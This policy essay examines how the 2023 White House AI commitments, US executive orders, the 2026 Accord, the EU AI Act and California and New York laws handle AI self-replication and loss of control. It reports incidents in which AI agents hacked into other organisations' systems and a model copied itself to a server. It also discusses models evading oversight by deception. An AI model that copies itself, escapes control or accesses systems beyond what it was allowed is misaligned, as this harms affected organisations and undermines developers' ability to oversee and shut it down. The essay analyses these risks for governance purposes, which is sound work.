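Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their commitments. In Section 4.2, he directed the Commerce Department to require companies developing the most powerful models to keep the government informed about their training plans, weight protection and red-teaming results. According to the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, so reporting would be mandatory for the companies in scope.

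The duty to report red-teaming results had two stages. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools "to influence real or virtual events", and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". Once NIST had written the guidance, companies would report the results of tests based on it.

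These are four of the five subjects in commitment one, in the same order, so the drafters very probably worked from the July text. They left out societal risks, along with chemical and radiological weapons, but kept self-replication. They also added "propagation", which could be broader. For example, a large model that installs a smaller one on other people's devices is arguably propagating something without copying itself.

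Loss of control appears in a different part of the order, the definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This was a large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

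That example treated loss of control as equal to weapons and hacking, which the commitments hadn't done. But it defined the danger narrowly, because it required deception or obfuscation. A model that openly copied itself to a rented server and logged every step might not fit. The definition did cover models whose developers had added safeguards, so a company couldn't avoid it by training a model to refuse.

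The rest of the order's safety section mostly concerns misuse. Biden told NIST to develop benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. He told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. He didn't ask any agency to develop a test for self-replication.

### What the reporting duty changed

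Under the commitments, a company had to give self-replication significant attention in its testing but could keep the result private. The order didn't require the test, because its temporary clause covered only red-teaming "that the company has conducted", but it did require the company to give the government its results. Together, the two texts meant that a signatory that kept its promise to test would also have to report the result to the government.

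A company that hadn't signed the commitments could comply with the order by reporting that it had no results on self-replication. Even a signatory had a reason to limit its testing, since it would have to report any unfavorable results to the Commerce Department. Biden could have removed this incentive by requiring companies to state whether they had tested for each subject.

The order also covered models that the commitments didn't, because companies had to report on training that was under way or planned, whether or not they meant to release the model. An internal prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face incident of 2026 would have been covered if it was large enough. The reports went only to the government, so the public would have learned nothing from them. The order didn't specify what should happen if a model replicated itself.

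Until the Commerce Department chose its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The law firm Covington (2023) pointed out that the requirements might not affect most AI systems, though agencies could widen the scope later.

A limit based on computing power suits self-replication badly. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the Qwen model that spread across four computers in Palisade Research's experiment, would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 617 trillion tokens:

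10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.17 × 10¹⁴

Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 family. A model of this size would fall far below the order's limit and could still copy itself. In 2023, when GPT-4 failed at replication, it was reasonable to expect the largest models to replicate first. But the order, which set a lower limit for biology, had no similar limit to catch small models that were unusually good at computer work.

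The Commerce Department never made the reporting duty a permanent regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey of developers and, in September 2024, proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from companies training models above the limit. The bureau hadn't issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order four months later.

### Autonomy in the 2024 security memorandum

In October 2024, Biden issued *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the national security memorandum that his order had called for. It made the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body within NIST, the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The memorandum listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" as subjects for the institute's unclassified tests.

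This is the clearest reference to autonomy in the US executive texts. In 2023 the White House had named self-replication but not autonomy, and in 2024 it did the reverse. The institute's first tests were to examine whether a model could help with cyberattacks and weapons, and whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". A replication test would fit under system autonomy, but so would a test of long software tasks that involved no copying. The word "malicious" also makes the instruction a poor fit for a model that copies itself only to finish a job.

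NIST's draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was narrower and concerned people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. NIST published the first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, which added advice on chemical, biological and cyber misuse.

The order required companies to report test results on four subjects, including self-replication, only until NIST issued final guidance. After that, companies would have reported on tests based on the guidance. If NIST had finished a document about misuse and written nothing further on red-teaming, the express duty to report self-replication results might have disappeared even without a change of president.

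### Revocation and the turn to security

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three days later he signed an order directing his advisers to review all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the rescinded one (Federal Register, 2025). The rescission ended companies' federal duty to report self-replication results and removed the basis for the proposed Commerce rule.

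In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It said the centre would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had listed the same three misuse risks alongside system autonomy, which the department left out. The phrase "such as" allows CAISI to test for autonomy too, but a company reading the announcement would not have expected such tests.

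The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, directed CAISI to evaluate leading models for national security risks and gave cyberattacks and weapons as its main examples. It didn't mention self-replication or loss of control. The plan also proposed funding a research programme on interpretability, robustness and "AI control systems", which might eventually help developers keep control of a model that tried to spread. This proposal didn't ask companies to test anything.

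### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to pre-release testing on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Under the order, companies can choose to give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. Models qualify through a classified process, which the Congressional Research Service reports is based on their cyber capabilities.

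That process could miss a model that replicates without hacking, for instance by renting servers. The government might still discover that a qualifying model could copy itself, but the order directs it to examine the model for offensive and defensive uses in cyber operations.

Senator Mark Warner welcomed the policy but accused the administration of redoing "something it hastily dismantled in its first year" (O'Brien, 2026, Associated Press). Warner was right that the government had resumed examining powerful models before release. But Trump restored only part of what he had revoked, because Biden's order had also required companies to report results and had named self-replication.

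The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the framework for the voluntary reviews. On 9 September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was still urging Trump to publish it. Officials may have added autonomy or replication to the reviews, but the public, including a company's customers, would have no way of knowing.

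National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued on 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The instruction covers systems the government uses, so it would not apply to a model that escaped from a company's own research servers.

The Congressional Research Service describes these texts as part of a shift from safety, which includes making AI systems act in line with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. This fits the treatment of self-replication reasonably well, since self-replication raises both kinds of concern and the newer texts cover only its use by hackers in any detail. The government also had tools other than voluntary review. The agency's report mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with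 advanced cyber capabilities.

### The Accord of September 2026

In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All of these companies except xAI had made the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

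Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as three instructions to the companies: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), described the approach as light regulation and a change from June, when Trump had wanted the government to scrutinise models before their release.

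The Accord asks each company for four "layers of controls and audits". The table compares them with the July 2023 text.

| Point | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| When the main safety duty applies | Major public releases of new models | Training and deployment |
| Dangers named | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; tool use; self-replication; societal risks | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; models that hack or gain unintended access |
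| What the company does about them | Designs a red-teaming programme | Monitors capabilities and alignment, and prevents hacking |
| Outside experts | Take part in red-teaming | Audit whether the company's controls work |
| Responsibility inside the company | Not assigned | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Response to a bad result | Not stated | The company fixes the problem |
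| Publication | Testing procedures and a report on each significant new model | Not among the four layers |
| Work with other companies | Shares standards and information on risks | Meets regularly to set standards |
| Weights, rewards for finding flaws, watermarks, research on societal risks | A commitment on each | Not among the four layers |
| Future law | Companies intend to continue until regulations cover "substantially the same issues" | Turning the steps into law "may make sense" |

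The Accord doesn't name self-replication or autonomy. The closest language is in its first layer, where companies promise to monitor their models' "alignment" and to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. This wording concerns loss of control, and it appears in the same sentence as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.

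The Accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments on models that spread by breaking into other computers. It calls on companies to prevent this behaviour, rather than just give attention to the capacity for self-replication. Unlike the 2023 promise to red-team, the Accord also applies during training, so it would have covered the OpenAI prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

It is weaker for replication that involves no break-in. Meta's Muse Spark copied itself to a server it could already reach, and a company might dispute whether that was access "in unintended ways". If a person tells a model to spread across rented servers, the access is intended and the model doesn't need to hack anything. In 2023 the companies had agreed to look for the ability to make copies, however it might be used. Under the Accord, a company whose model replicates easily could tell no one, on the grounds that the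 model has never done so unprompted.

The role of the outside auditor also changed. In 2023, independent experts were to help find out what a model could do. The Accord's auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that they were, even if nobody had tested the model for replication. The signatories also didn't agree on a common auditor or method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so two audits might examine different things.

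The document's scope has similar gaps. It addresses "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, but its four layers set no size or level of ability at which a model counts as frontier. The July 2023 text at least named models for comparison.

### After the signing

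On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the subjects in the force's reported charter, which include biosecurity, cybersecurity, energy, transport and the water supply, but not self-replication. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards.

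Such a law could restore some of what companies had to report under Executive Order 14110. Much would depend on whether "attempts to bypass safeguards" included attempts by the model. If the phrase covered only attempts by users and outside attackers, a company might not have to report that its model had tried to copy its own weights out of the company's systems.

The White House met the Accord's signatories again on 3 December and set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim for their board committees to conduct a first compliance review by then.

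These dates make the Accord easier to check than the commitments, which had none. An outsider can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards exist, and the companies set those standards themselves. The controls could still come to include self-replication at that stage, particularly since a model that installs itself on an outside server would be using a system in an unexpected way.

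### From the White House to the G7 and the EU

In the preamble to the July 2023 text, the White House promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7, a group of seven large democracies and the EU, published a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order. The code asks developers to consider, among other risks, those of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models".

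Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the same phrase. The recital lists risks that "international approaches" have identified so far. It also mentions weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, the control of physical systems and bias, much as commitment one does.

The White House wording probably reached the EU text through the G7 code. The White House text covered only models copying themselves, while the G7 and EU texts add "or training other models". Both also add interference with critical infrastructure to the White House's item on physical systems. EU drafters working directly from the White House text would have been unlikely to make the same additions by chance. The match doesn't prove who copied from whom, since the EU helped write the G7 code and some of the same officials may have worked on both.

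Recital 110 goes further than the American text in one respect by listing "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" alongside deliberate misuse, which helps explain why self-replication might be dangerous even if no criminal is involved.

A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The duties are in Article 55, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them adversarially, and assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's July 2025 code of practice sets out how a company can do this. It makes loss of control one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists the ability to self-replicate among the model capabilities a company should consider when it looks for risks.

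The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Google used nearly the same words in its framework two months later, and Microsoft did so in 2026. This is reasonable evidence that European rules shaped how those companies describe the danger more than their White House commitments did.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused. Article 55 still applies to Meta if it puts a sufficiently powerful model on the EU market, though the company can propose another way of complying.

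### State laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, doesn't use the word "self-replication". It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, including expert-level help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

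A company therefore has to consider replication if it could foreseeably lead to a disaster, but it doesn't have to report that a model made a harmless copy of itself in a test. SB 53 also covers risks from models that a company uses internally, including the risk that one might evade oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework takes the phrase "circumventing oversight mechanisms" from this part of the law.

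New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely. The table lists the main provisions of the EU and state laws.

| Law | Closest provision to the self-replication item | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Recital 110 names models copying themselves; Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks | Developers that put the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market; the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission from 2 August 2026 |
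| California's SB 53 | A model evading the control of its developer or user | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Large developers of similar models | 1 January 2027 |

All three depend on computing power, so they share the weakness of Biden's order. Even at the EU's lower limit, a 27-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on about 62 trillion tokens before the Act presumed that it posed a systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a smaller model, but only after someone notices that it is dangerous.

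The Hugging Face incident shows another limit of California's law, SB 53. The law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody reported any injuries at Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test at the time, so lawyers could argue over whether this provision applies.

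### Whether regulations have replaced the commitments

The companies said in July 2023 that they intended their commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House didn't specify which country's regulations it meant, how many of the issues they had to cover, or who would decide whether this condition had been met.

For companies that sell in Europe, the AI Act is the strongest candidate for a law that covers "substantially" the same issues as the voluntary commitments. It mentions self-replication and requires adversarial testing, protection against cyberattacks, technical documentation and labels on AI-generated content. It doesn't cover commitments seven and eight, on societal research and socially useful AI, but a lawyer could still argue that the overlap is substantial because those two are aims more than rules.

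The White House probably meant American regulations. In the preamble, it promises executive action and "bipartisan legislation" at home, and treats work with allies as a separate effort. It would also be odd if a law that protects people in the EU had ended a promise to the US government about models released to Americans.

SB 53 is an American law, but it deals with catastrophic risks and barely covers watermarks, bias or privacy. It also binds companies only because they do business with one state, and the same objection applies to New York's law and Illinois's SB 315. If the clause applies to each commitment separately, SB 53 might have replaced some of commitment one for the largest developers. Even then, evading control is a different issue from making copies, because a model that copies itself on a criminal's instructions may have escaped its developer's control but not its user's.

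No federal regulation comes close to triggering the clause. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service found only proposals, including a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment and a discussion draft on transparency and security testing. Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. If that standard were weak, it could leave companies with fewer legal duties on loss of control than California now imposes. The Accord can't trigger the clause either, because it is also voluntary.

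In 2023, Executive Order 14110 imposed a legal duty covering some of the same subjects as the commitments, but it didn't end them. The order didn't require companies to test, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule. The White House clearly still considered the commitments in effect nine months later, when it announced that Apple had signed them.

### Whether they still stand

The formal case that the commitments still stand is strong. The condition for ending them hasn't been met in the United States. Trump's January 2025 review covered agency actions under Executive Order 14110, and the companies had made most of their commitments before that order existed. Wang and colleagues also concluded that rescinding the order didn't undo the commitments. Anthropic restored them to its website in 2025.

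The argument that the commitments have lapsed rests on what the government and the companies have done since. Wang and colleagues recorded that the 2023 White House said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but that administration has left office. The next administration negotiated a new document with five of the same companies and asked for different things. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave self-replication a lower priority in their safety policies without explaining how this fitted with their promise to give it significant attention. The companies wrote only that they "intend" the commitments to last, so a company that quietly changed its mind might not have broken its word.

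A voluntary promise can remain in effect on paper while no one asks the company to keep it. For self-replication, the fact that no one asks matters more than the promise's formal status, because companies that test for it now have more pressing reasons to do so, such as the EU's rules and their own fear of another Hugging Face incident.

The 2023 commitments could still matter in court. Writing about the Accord in *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter observed that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The same reasoning applies to the 2023 commitments. If a model copied itself onto a hospital's computers and the hospital sued, its lawyers could point out that 16 companies had recognised this danger years earlier and agreed to look for it. The developer might reply that the commitments had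 lapsed, but that wouldn't explain why it had failed to test for a risk it knew about.
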